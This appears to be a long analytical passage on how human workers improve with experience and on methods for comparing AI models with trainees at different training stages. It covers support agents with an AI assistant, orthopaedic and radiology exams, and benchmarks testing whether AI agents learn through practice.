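*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports how workers' performance in an office job varied with time in the job. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by text chat for a large software company. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, and an agent could handle more than one at a time. The main measure was the number of chats an agent successfully resolved per hour.

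Agents who never had AI help resolved about 1.8 chats an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a rise of 39%. Unlike the installers' figures, these are averages of whoever was still in the job at each point. Contact centres lose an estimated 60% of their agents each year, so much of the rise could come from slower agents leaving.

The company gave some agents an AI assistant, mostly during the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 chats an hour within two months and more than 3 after five months. Others received it in their fifth month. They had improved at the same rate as agents without it until then, and improved much faster afterwards. A chart in *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) shows this group reaching about 3.2 chats an hour by the tenth month.

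These results are for people working with AI help. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, and the agent decided what to send. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Nobody measured how many chats the assistant could have resolved without an agent, so this result doesn't show that the assistant itself had the skill of a six-month employee.

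It is also unclear how much the agents learned, because an agent can do better simply by copying good suggestions. The researchers avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason. But the agents kept at least some of what the assistant showed them. When software failures made it unavailable, agents who had been using it still did better than before they got it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

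The assistant had been trained partly on the conversations of the company's best agents. Its effect on beginners suggests that some of what people learn in this job can be put into words and given to a newcomer, like the notes about the monthly sales report. However, managers chose who got the assistant and when, and the agents they chose were already resolving more chats per hour (2.0, against 1.7 for agents who never got it), so part of the gap between the curves could reflect who was chosen. When the researchers followed the same agents over time and adjusted for their experience, the assistant raised output by 15% on average.

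### A year can contain different kinds of practice

*A Matter of Balance* analyses 5,711 software maintenance tasks that 88 people completed at an offshore software support operation. People who specialised were more productive, but those with a balance of specialised and varied work did best. Too much variety could get in the way of learning.

Time in the job is only a rough measure of practice. Suppose two programmers each complete 60 repairs in their first year. One does 45 on the payroll system and 15 on related systems, while the other does two on each of 30 unrelated systems. A tenure curve places both at twelve months, although the first had far more chance to learn from repetition. To explain a difference between them, a tester needs a record of their tasks as well as their starting dates.

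### When nobody improves but the average does

Among the five analysts in the first section, departures exaggerated a real gain. Departures can also produce a rising tenure curve without any learning. In this invented group of claims clerks, nobody's daily output changes all year:

| Clerk | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | left | left |
| B | 12 | left | left |
| C | 14 | 14 | left |
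| D | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| E | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of those still there | 15 | 17 | 18 |

The average rises by 20%, and the rise looks like a typical learning curve, with a larger gain in the first half of the year than in the second. Promotions can lower the average. If the company had kept A, B, C and D and promoted E and F out of the group, the average would have fallen to 13.

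At the windshield installer Safelite, output appeared to rise more than 50% faster in the early months when Shaw and Lazear compared people with different lengths of service than when they followed the same people over time. Among installers who joined on hourly pay, those who left within six months had fitted about 30% fewer windshields in their first month than those who stayed. They also improved less between the first and fourth months, when their output rose by roughly 31%, compared with 57% for those who stayed.

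Following individuals removes the false rise, but it can't show how much the people who left would have improved if they had stayed. A company that wants to predict how its next ten recruits will do should report how many of the last ten left and how much the rest improved.

### Harder work, higher pay and faster work

A tenure curve can also hide improvement. Managers often give better employees harder work, so an accountant who gets 9 out of 10 simple accounts right in January may get 8 out of 10 complicated ones right in December. Her score has fallen, although she may be much better at the job. The software company largely avoided this problem because it gave each chat to whichever agent was available. Elsewhere, a tester could save some of January's accounts and have the accountant's newer colleagues do them, or compare only accounts of similar difficulty.

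Pay is a poor substitute for output, though it is easy to find in company records. At Safelite, a new installer's hourly pay stayed flat for the first 19 months while output rose steeply. Average pay rose with time in the job, but only because lower-paid installers were more likely to leave. With only payroll data, someone who followed individual installers could have concluded that they learned nothing, while someone who compared averages could have concluded that the company rewarded their learning.

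Shaw and Lazear estimate that output peaked in the second year and then fell, while hourly pay kept rising for several years. They suspect that experienced installers got bored and put in less effort. The evidence for this later pattern is weaker than for the early curve, because the records cover only 19 months and the researchers had to build a ten-year curve from short stretches of different people's careers.

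Speed and quality can also change separately. With the AI assistant, support agents handled about 15% more chats an hour. The share they resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction barely changed. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. For the installers, the number of windshields they fitted doesn't measure how well they fitted them.

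Combining measures of speed and accuracy doesn't always settle whether someone has improved. If a clerk processes 10 claims a day with one error and later processes 15 with three errors, her correct claims rise from 9 to 12, but her error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A company that can correct an error in five minutes will prefer the later performance, but one that loses a customer with every error may not.

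### How the curves differ between jobs

The curves from real jobs have the same general shape as those from the experiments, with rapid early gains followed by slower ones. The economist Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved a great deal in their first few months, but those with more than six months in the job showed no noticeable further gains.

The size and length of the gains differ:

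| Job | Rise in output | When most of the rise was over | Same people followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield installer, hourly pay | 73% | After about four months | Yes |
| Windshield installer, piece rates | 55% | After about two months | Yes |
| Support agent without AI | 39% | Agents were still improving after six months | No |

Chats per hour and windshields per day are different measures, and the support agents' figure includes the effect of agents leaving, so their smaller rise doesn't show that they had less to learn. The timing is easier to compare, and it suggests that support work takes longer to learn than fitting windshields.

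There is also no single human rate of improvement to compare with the trend across AI releases. An installer on hourly pay improved by 31% in one month at the start, and by about 4% over a six-month period later in the same year. Anyone who claims that AI improves faster or slower than people in a job has to say how long those people have been in it. AI could easily improve more slowly than a beginner but faster than someone with two years' experience.

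For most professional jobs, it is hard to estimate even the rough shape of the learning curve. Shaw and Lazear explain that they needed to study a job in which people work individually and produce something countable, which limited them to fairly simple work. They expect people in more complex jobs to improve more slowly and for longer. Consultants, lawyers, budget analysts and managers often work in teams, and a senior colleague may rewrite a junior's draft before it goes out. A company's records of finished work show what the team can do, but not how much the junior has learned.

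Many AI benchmarks also cover these jobs, but their human results don't show how fast people improve. GDPval and METR both relied on experienced professionals, without a matched group of beginners. Professional exams taken at different stages of training and the US military's hands-on performance tests come closer to showing this, since people with different amounts of experience face similar tasks.

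A firm could build a better curve from work it already has. An accounting firm, for example, could collect the uncorrected first drafts that its junior staff wrote in their first, sixth and twelfth months, including those by people who later left. Reviewers would mark the drafts without knowing who wrote them or when, and record each assignment's difficulty and the hours it took. The firm could then plot the average mark for everyone alongside the gains of those who stayed the whole year.

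## Placing AI results on a human experience scale

The curves in the previous section show people's average performance at each stage of experience. People often use such a curve in reverse, to convert an AI model's score into a level of human experience. If second-year trainees average 60% on a test and a model also scores 60%, they say the model is as good as a second-year trainee. A model's *experience equivalent* is the amount of training at which people's average score matches the model's. AI companies make this comparison informally when they call a system "intern-level".

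### The calculation

A tester gives the same test to at least two AI models and to people at several stages of training, then averages the people's scores at each stage. In this invented example, the people are trainees in a five-year programme.

| Training year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55% | 60% | 64% | 67% | 69% |

One model scores 57%, which is two fifths of the way from the first-year average (55%) to the second-year average (60%), so it is at year 1.4. A second model, released 14 months later, scores 68%, which is halfway between the fourth- and fifth-year averages, so it is at year 4.5. The release trend between the two models is therefore 3.1 training years in 14 months, or about 2.7 training years per calendar year.

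The rate is very sensitive to errors at the top of the scale. If lenient marking raised the later model's score from 65% to 68%, correcting it would move the model from year 4.5 to about year 3.3 and cut the rate from 2.7 to 1.7. A three-point error matters less for the earlier model. If its score was three points too low and should have been 60%, it would move only from year 1.4 to year 2. The effect differs because trainees gain 5 points between the first two years and 2 points between the last two, so one point equals a fifth of a year at the bottom of the scale and half a year at the top.

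Chance can cause larger errors than that. If the test has 200 questions, the 95% interval for a score of 68% runs from about 61.5% to 74.5%. The lower end corresponds to year 2.4, and the upper end is above every trainee group's score. The tester can then say only that the later model is at year 2.4 or beyond.

A model that scores more than 69% has no experience equivalent on this scale. Extending the line by 2 points a year would put a score of 75% at year 8, but nobody has tested people in their eighth year. They might score lower than the trainees if they have forgotten material outside their own specialty.

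### Orthopaedic residents

Doctors in the United States train in their specialty as *residents*, and residency in orthopaedic surgery lasts five years. Residents in all five years take the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination (OITE), a multiple-choice exam of about 275 questions from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS). According to AAOS's *OITE 2025 Technical Report*, average scores rise significantly over the five years.

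The human data for this scale are unusually solid. *ChatGPT's Performance on the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination (OITE)* (Goswami, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists between 879 and 911 residents in each training year for the 2021 exam. Residents leaving their programs also seem to have little effect on the averages, since the exam had 895 third-year residents in 2020, 895 fourth-years in 2021 and 893 fifth-years in 2022.

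The early ChatGPT results are now out of date. Goswami and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the exams from 2018 to 2022, and it scored between 35% and 47%. That was below the national average for first-year residents in every year except 2021, when the difference wasn't significant. Jain, Gottlich and colleagues (2024) could use only 360 of 635 questions in *Assessing ChatGPT's orthopedic in-service training exam performance and applicability in the field*, so ChatGPT and the residents didn't really take the same exam.

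GPT-4's placement ranged from below first-year residents to about level with fifth-year residents, which shows how much a placement can depend on the questions and the setup. In one study covered by the review *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, it scored 49% on 260 questions from the 2019 exam, where first-year residents averaged 53%. In *Comparitive performance of artificial intelligence-based large language models*, its score on 189 questions from the 2022 exam was statistically indistinguishable from those of third-, fourth- and fifth-year residents. In a further study, it scored 69.1%, or 77.8% when the researchers described the images in words.

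More recent studies used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Questions | Model | Score | Fifth-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 from the 2024 exam | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 73% |
| 412 in the style of the exam, 2023–24 | GPT-5 | 76.0% | 74.2–75.3% |
| The same 412 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1% | 74.2–75.3% |

The first row comes from *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026). The other two come from *Performance of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Orthopaedic In-Training Examination* (2026), as summarised in the review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*. The review takes its fifth-year range from published figures, so the residents may not have answered exactly those 412 questions.

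All three scores are above the top of the scale, but GPT-5's lead is small. With 203 questions, the 95% interval for its score of 78.3% runs from about 72% to 84%, which includes the fifth-year average. Singh and Chandrasekhar ran the test only once, on the ordinary ChatGPT website. They don't mention turning off web search, which residents can't use in the exam.

These results allow a rough estimate of an actual rate of progress. Singh and Chandrasekhar cite a study in which GPT-3.5 averaged 54.3% on the 2020–2022 exams, about the same as first-year residents. ChatGPT launched with that model in November 2022, and GPT-5 followed 32 months later. Moving from the first-year to the fifth-year average in that time is a gain of four training years, or 1.5 per calendar year. The true rate could be higher, because GPT-5 may be beyond the fifth year and Goswami and colleagues placed GPT-3.5 below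 the first. But the two models took different exams, and GPT-5 could process images that GPT-3.5 couldn't.

Many other studies don't give even a rough rate because they report only one human average. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, residents from all years combined averaged 64.9% on 107 questions, and ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1%. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, 153 Polish doctors averaged 72.5% on 120 questions from their specialist exam. ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Performance of large language models* (Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1), but it used a simulated urology exam, which has no official scores by training year, so a tester would have to recruit trainees to take it.

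### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with trainees and qualified radiologists. The test used 50 difficult cases, each with a single correct diagnosis, and provided an image but no patient history. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested in August 2025, with 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

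Three months later, the same group gave the 50 cases to Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. It scored 51% through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* describes Gemini as the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees.

That claim depends on a trainee average of 45%, which doesn't match the rest of the original paper. Datta and colleagues also list the trainees' scores by type of image, which were 57% on the 24 CT scans, 58% on the 13 MRI scans and 53% on the 13 X-rays. These give an average of 56%. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 5 points below the trainees through the web interface and 1 point above them through the programming interface.

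RadLE's results can't be converted into years of experience. The human readers ranged from first-year residents to senior radiologists, but RadLE combines the four trainees into one group. A model that scores between the trainees and the radiologists could be at the level of a third-year trainee or someone about to qualify.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version of the test, which has 200 cases and covers 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Readers also state how confident they are. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and came close to the radiologists.

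The scoring rule can change how models rank because it penalises guessing. Suppose one model answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right. If each right answer gains a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores 60 − 40 = 20. Another model gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 50, so it scores 40. The second model is safer to work with, although it gets fewer cases right. Each model's experience equivalent would also differ between this rule and simple accuracy, and so might the trainees'.

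### What the method has going for it

Years of training are a familiar unit, so a head of department who can't tell whether a model's score of 61% is good will understand that second-year trainees average 60%. The human averages also come from people who took the test, whereas nobody knows what a competent employee would score on the exams that del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had a model write.

The human scale also shows when a small gain in score can represent a lot of experience. In the invented programme, trainees need a year to get from 67% to 69%.

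### An exam score is not skill at the job

A second-year resident who scores 60% on the OITE has also examined patients, assisted in operations and learned when to call a senior surgeon. The exam doesn't test most of these skills, but among residents the score is a fair guide to them because residents learn them in the same programme as the exam material. A model acquired its exam knowledge differently, so the same score is a much poorer guide to its other abilities. Singh and Chandrasekhar note that OITE scores correlate with success in the first part of the surgeons' certification, but that part is also an exam.

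They also found a weakness in GPT-5 that its exam score doesn't reflect. They had asked it to support each answer with a reference, then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the 159 correct ones. A third of these 88 references either didn't exist or didn't support the claim. The rate was 50% for wrong answers and 16% for correct ones. Because wrong answers were overrepresented in the sample, the rate over all 203 questions would be lower, at about 23%. Many supervisors would be alarmed by a resident who did this, whatever the resident's exam score.

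Defenders of the method can reply that testers should name the test when they state the result. "GPT-5 scores like a fifth-year resident on written orthopaedic questions" may well be true. To make a broader claim, a tester would have to build the scale from samples of actual work, such as treatment plans written by residents in each year.

### One number for an uneven set of skills

An average can also hide large differences between skills. These radiology scores are invented:

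| Skill | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming rare diseases | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Finding common fractures | 70% | 80% | 86% | 72% |
| Noticing that two scans show different patients | 92% | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| Average | 64% | 72% | 78% | 72% |

The model's average score is the same as a second-year trainee's. It names rare diseases better than third-years do, but it misses about a quarter of the mismatched scans, which beginners nearly always notice. A department would therefore be making a serious mistake if it gave the model a second-year's duties.

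Real models are uneven too. In the study with 412 orthopaedic questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2% on text-only questions and 74.2% on those with images. On one RadLE chest X-ray, GPT-5 correctly described signs of overinflated lungs and then concluded that the X-ray was normal. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that no general-purpose model passed any of 70 papers in a simulation of the rapid-reporting test that British radiologists had to take until 2025. The report's publisher has a competing radiology model and wrote the simulation, so the result needs independent confirmation. Still, a model could plausibly beat trainees on RadLE's rare cases and fail a test of quick, routine reading. *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, similarly suggests that rare, difficult cases may expose a system's limits, while large numbers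 of routine cases may better show how it would perform in a clinic.

The usual remedy is a separate scale for each skill, but this requires many more questions. The OITE covers 10 subject areas, with about 27 questions in each. With 27 questions, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 18 points either way, which is wider than the 14-point range from first to fifth year in the invented programme.

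Some skills can't be measured on an experience scale. In RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026), 17 radiologists with 0 to 40 years' experience tried to tell real X-rays from AI-generated ones. Once they knew that some were fake, they averaged 75% on one set of images. Their accuracy did not correlate with experience, so a model that scored 75% would match beginners and veterans equally well.

### Questions the model may have seen before

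The 203 OITE questions that Singh and Chandrasekhar used were on sale online, with official explanations. If they were in GPT-5's training data, part of its score may come from memory. Residents also practise on old questions, but their averages come from an exam that was new to them.

Datta and colleagues keep the RadLE cases unpublished so that models don't train on them. Another solution is to use an exam that people took after the model's release. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tests four small open models on the 2018 to 2025 Spanish entrance exams for specialist training. All four models came out before candidates took the 2025 exam, so they can't have trained on its questions.

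A tester can use such a series to estimate how much a model gains from having seen the questions before. If a model beats the average candidate by 12 points on the old papers but only 4 on the new one, much of its lead on the old papers probably came from having seen the questions. Comparing leads instead of raw scores allows for the new paper being harder. The Spanish study also repeats the image questions with the picture removed or replaced. If a model does just as well without the picture, its score isn't evidence that it can read images.

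### A model has no years of training

A resident's years of training include treating patients, making mistakes and being corrected. Developers train a model on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, often in a few months, and there is no sensible way to convert that into years of experience. Counting years of residency also leaves out earlier training, since a first-year resident has already been through medical school.

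This objection doesn't apply if the experience equivalent only describes performance, as horsepower only describes a car's power. But the rate of 2.7 training years per calendar year is still a trend across model releases, so it doesn't mean that a model learns 2.7 times as fast as a trainee.

### When "as good as a second-year trainee" is justified

To claim that a model performs at the level of a second-year trainee, researchers need a test on which second-years do clearly better than first-years and clearly worse than third-years. They also need enough people in each year to estimate that year's average score well, and four trainees are too few. The people and the model must answer the same questions, with the same images, reference material and time limits, and the questions must be new to both. The model also has to be near second-year level on each important skill, including easy ones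 on which second-years almost never make mistakes.

Having enough questions is the hardest condition to meet. In the invented programme, a score is closest to the second-year average if it falls between 57.5% and 62%. With 275 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% interval from about 54% to 66%, so the model could be anywhere from just below first-year level to between third and fourth year. For the whole interval to fit within the second-year range, the test needs about 1,800 questions, nearly seven times as many as the OITE. Comparing the model with the trainees question by question could reduce that number.

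None of the published results described here meets all of these conditions. A test that did could support a statement such as "On new written questions about treating fractures, this model scores about the same as second-year trainees who had the same time and no reference books." A hospital could use that to decide whether the model should help trainees revise for their exams, but it would need a scale based on treatment plans to decide whether the model should plan treatment.

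## Testing whether an AI system learns on the job

An experience equivalent compares an AI model with trainees at one point in time. A year later, the second-year trainees are in their third year, and anyone who has used a model alongside them will want to know whether that same model has also improved with practice.

An AI system's scores can rise even if it hasn't learned on the job. The later tasks may have been easier, the system may have had more tries, or it may have been repeating a task whose answer was in its notes.

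### How to isolate a practice gain

A tester can check each of these explanations separately. The wholesale company in the invented example has already ruled out an easier month, by giving Model A the same December data with and without its notes. It could add three more runs:

| What Model A prepares | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| December report, no notes | 13 |
| December report, with its own notes | 16 |
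| December report, with equally long notes from another company | 13 |
| December report, no notes, best of three attempts | 15 |
| January report again, with its own notes | 19 |

The other company's notes don't help, so the 3-point gain comes from what Model A's notes contain, not from having more text to read.

Taking the best of three attempts shows how much of the gain could come from extra effort alone. Writing notes after every report and reading them before the next one costs money. If it costs as much as two extra attempts, the company could have bought those attempts instead and gained 2 of the 3 points without any learning, provided that someone can tell which attempt is best.

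The score of 19 on the old January report is the least useful because Model A's notes may include the supervisor's corrections to that report, and the model could score high by copying them. To measure what the model has learned about the job, the tester needs a report the model hasn't seen.

Published tests differ in how far the system must transfer what it learns. Some measure progress within one long task, and others have the system repeat a task from the beginning. A few give it new tasks in surroundings it already knows, which is closest to what an employee does from month to month.

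### Twelve hours on one task

In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance gave AI agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Of these, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional office work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. According to the researchers' records, a task takes a human expert 57 hours on average. The office tasks come from finance, education, healthcare and law, and each would take someone with at least three years' experience about three days.

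The agents get feedback in two ways. They can run their own tests any number of times. They can also submit their work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments. In many of the office tasks, the judge imitates a client who reviews several drafts.

Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average of 51.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 (48.4), GPT-5.4 (39.3), GLM-5.1 (37.4) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (31.0). Opus 4.8 scored 47.0 on the office tasks.

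ByteDance found that the average score rises along an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached within t hours. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that ceiling. A larger β means more of the progress happens close to t_mid.

Opus 4.8's published averages nearly match a curve with a ceiling of 55, a t_mid of 0.8 hours and a β of 1. These values are a rough fit to the scores, not ByteDance's own estimates. After 4 hours, t_mid/t is 0.2, so the formula gives 55 ÷ 1.2 = 45.8.

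| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's average score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

On this curve, another 12 hours would add less than 2 points.

The close fit is only weak support for the curve. Three other S-shaped formulas fit ByteDance's data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. ByteDance also used the first 6.5 hours of each run to predict the second half, with a typical error below 1 point. But Opus 4.8 gained only about 3 points in that half, so there was little change to predict. The curve also describes only the average, while scores on single tasks often stay flat for hours and then jump.

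In one of those single runs, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Of those versions, 27 raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came after the judge's marks for each part showed which part was weakest. The agent clearly found out a lot about this signal, but EdgeBench's scores don't measure whether any of it would help with a second signal.

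### A best score can rise without learning

The formula tracks the best score so far, which can't fall. If an agent scores 40, then 25, then 30, its best score stays at 40 and doesn't reflect the two worse attempts.

An agent's best score also rises through luck as it makes more attempts. Suppose an agent learns nothing and submits a fresh attempt every 48 minutes, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 55. Its attempts average 27.5 throughout, but the best of n attempts averages 55 × n/(n + 1), which is 45.8 after 4 hours (5 attempts), 50.0 after 8 hours (10 attempts) and 51.6 after 12 hours (15 attempts).

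These are exactly the values in the formula's row of the table. When β is 1, ByteDance's formula is the same as the formula for the best of many random tries, so a curve of this shape is no evidence of learning. ByteDance explains the curve with a theory that each part of a task an agent solves helps it solve others. That may be true, but the random agent produces the same curve without this effect.

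Plotting the latest version's score alongside the best version's would help show whether an agent is learning. For the random agent, the latest version's line would be flat. ByteDance already has the data for this chart, since its software scores each agent's current work at fixed intervals without telling the agent the result.

ByteDance's researchers note that a rising best score doesn't prove an agent is learning, so they tested for it. Opus 4.8 had 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, under two conditions. In the first, it worked continuously and kept its files and the feedback. In the second, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best one counted. Restarting would make no difference to an agent that relied on luck. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously and 36.1 with restarts.

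The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, but learning may not account for all of it. An agent that restarts also loses its half-finished work and has to read the instructions six times. A person who had to throw away a report every two hours would write a worse one, even if they remembered the earlier drafts perfectly. To separate the two effects, ByteDance could give one fresh agent the files without the feedback history, and another the history without the files.

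### Does learning speed double every three months?

*EdgeBench* also claims that the speed at which agents learn doubles about every three months across successive models. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100 on average. They defined learning speed as the number of points a model gains in the first two hours. They plotted the speeds of models released since September 2025 on a logarithmic scale and fitted a line to the top two at each date.

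The two-hour gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an average of one doubling every 74 days. The fitted line, which uses more models, rises more slowly, doubling every three months. At that rate, the gain would have grown about 5.4-fold over the same period.

Choosing tasks with similar first scores is meant to remove differences in what the models already knew, but it can do so only in part. A model that knows a subject well might submit a rough version after ten minutes to see how the judge works, then spend the rest of the two hours doing what it could have done without feedback, and so appear to learn fast. ByteDance checked that newer models weren't simply submitting more often, and found that a larger share of their submissions improved on the best score. A stronger check would be to run the same models for two hours without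 the judge's feedback. If the newer models still gained much more than the older ones, most of their apparent learning speed would be skill they already had.

The trend also can't last, because the scale ends at 100. A model that starts at 7 and gains 30 points in two hours could double its gain once, to 60, but not twice. (METR's time horizons have doubled at a similar pace, but they measure something different, so neither figure confirms the other.)

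### People and agents with the same number of hours

ByteDance recorded how long experts would need for the tasks, but *EdgeBench* doesn't show how people's scores change hour by hour. Without that data, we can't tell whether 6.9 points is a lot to gain from experience, or whether a person's score would also level off after half a day.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared human experts and AI agents given different amounts of time. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster, and 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

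In those results, the 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted, for people as well as agents. The human score is therefore the best result from several experts and doesn't show how far one expert gets in four days. This weakens the case for treating the results as proof that people learn during a task and agents don't, as is often done. The evidence that people made better use of time comes mainly from the change between two hours and eight.

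The agents in RE-Bench are now two years old, and METR gave them larger time budgets by letting them make more attempts. Opus 4.8 now gets more out of 12 hours by working continuously than by restarting, and ByteDance has followed agents on some tasks for 72 hours. RE-Bench's finding that people overtake agents by the eighth hour may therefore no longer hold, but no new group of people has been tested on the same tasks.

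A more recent comparison counts actions instead of hours. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into an unfamiliar game-like environment and records how many actions each level takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. The chart supporting this result leaves out the levels that Astra didn't complete, just as METR's task times leave out failed human attempts.

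### The same bank customers four times

Tablan and colleagues tested agents on 97 cases from a simulated bank, with and without a memory of earlier cases. In each case, another AI model plays a customer, and the agent can search about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if it leaves the bank's database in the correct state.

Each agent went through all 97 cases four times. After each case, it was told whether it had succeeded, and in some tests it was also shown the correct sequence of steps if it had failed. It then wrote a rule for next time. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory when it was told only the outcome, and 2.6 times as often when it was also shown the correct steps. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only with the fuller feedback, went from a 24.8% success rate to 39.7%.

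The cases were the same in every round, so repeating them resembles giving Model A the January report again. The rules had to include the important values word for word, and an agent that found the right rule could follow it without understanding the bank's policy any better. Sonnet 5 still failed surprisingly often. Its 39.7% success rate is an average over all four rounds. If it succeeded about 25% of the time in the first round, it averaged about 45% in the other three, even though by then it had seen the correct steps for every case it had failed.

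With memory, Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 cases that it had never solved without it. Some of these successes may be luck. If the model solves a case 10% of the time without memory, it has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, and a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next four attempts, still without memory.

The study shows that an agent can store a correction and use it when the same problem comes back, which is useful in any office where problems recur. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory software, but they have released their data and testing program, so someone else could let an agent learn from half of the cases and test it on the other half.

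### Ten playthroughs of a board game

Epoch AI built a test, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, specifically to measure improvement through practice. Models repeatedly play a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training, and it requires planning but little spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes 2 to 4 hours to play the part Epoch uses, and mastering the game can take a person dozens of playthroughs.

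That part covers the first five days of the game's story, in which a player can achieve 21 objectives. The model has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but has to discover the objectives itself. A run consists of ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the score is the better of the last two. The model knows this from the start. Epoch now repeats the run five times for each model.

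Ten playthroughs produce far more text than a model can keep in its context, so the software regularly replaces older material with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The model can also write notes in files and read them later. Epoch encourages this because notes are the only way to keep specific details after compaction.

To measure how much the practice helped, Epoch also runs the same model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as it can immediately. The model's learning score is the difference between the two results. For example, a model that achieves 12 objectives with ten playthroughs and 9 with two has a learning score of 3. Both results are the better of two playthroughs, so luck helps them equally. The longer run costs several times as much, so a positive learning score means that practice helped, but not that it was the best way to spend the money.

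The first results came from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), which used an earlier version of the test with up to 30 playthroughs. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat with practice, far below an expert player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch warns that its early estimates were noisy.

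The models failed in ways that practice should have corrected. Attacks and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than 8, while random play gives about 5. The models also rarely tried new decks. Epoch distinguishes 32 deck types, but each model used a single type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and one model never switched.

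When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's written advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So they could make some use of good notes, but weren't writing such notes themselves. (A later and more detailed guide had a larger effect.)

In July 2026, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models had learning scores of 2 to 3. Epoch AI reports that the more capable models also take better notes.

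An advantage of 2 or 3 objectives is real but easy to confuse with the effect of a software change. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens (pieces of words) than when it happened much later. That is 2.8 of the 21 objectives, as much as most leading models gain from eight practice games. A learning score is therefore meaningful only if the long and short runs use the same settings.

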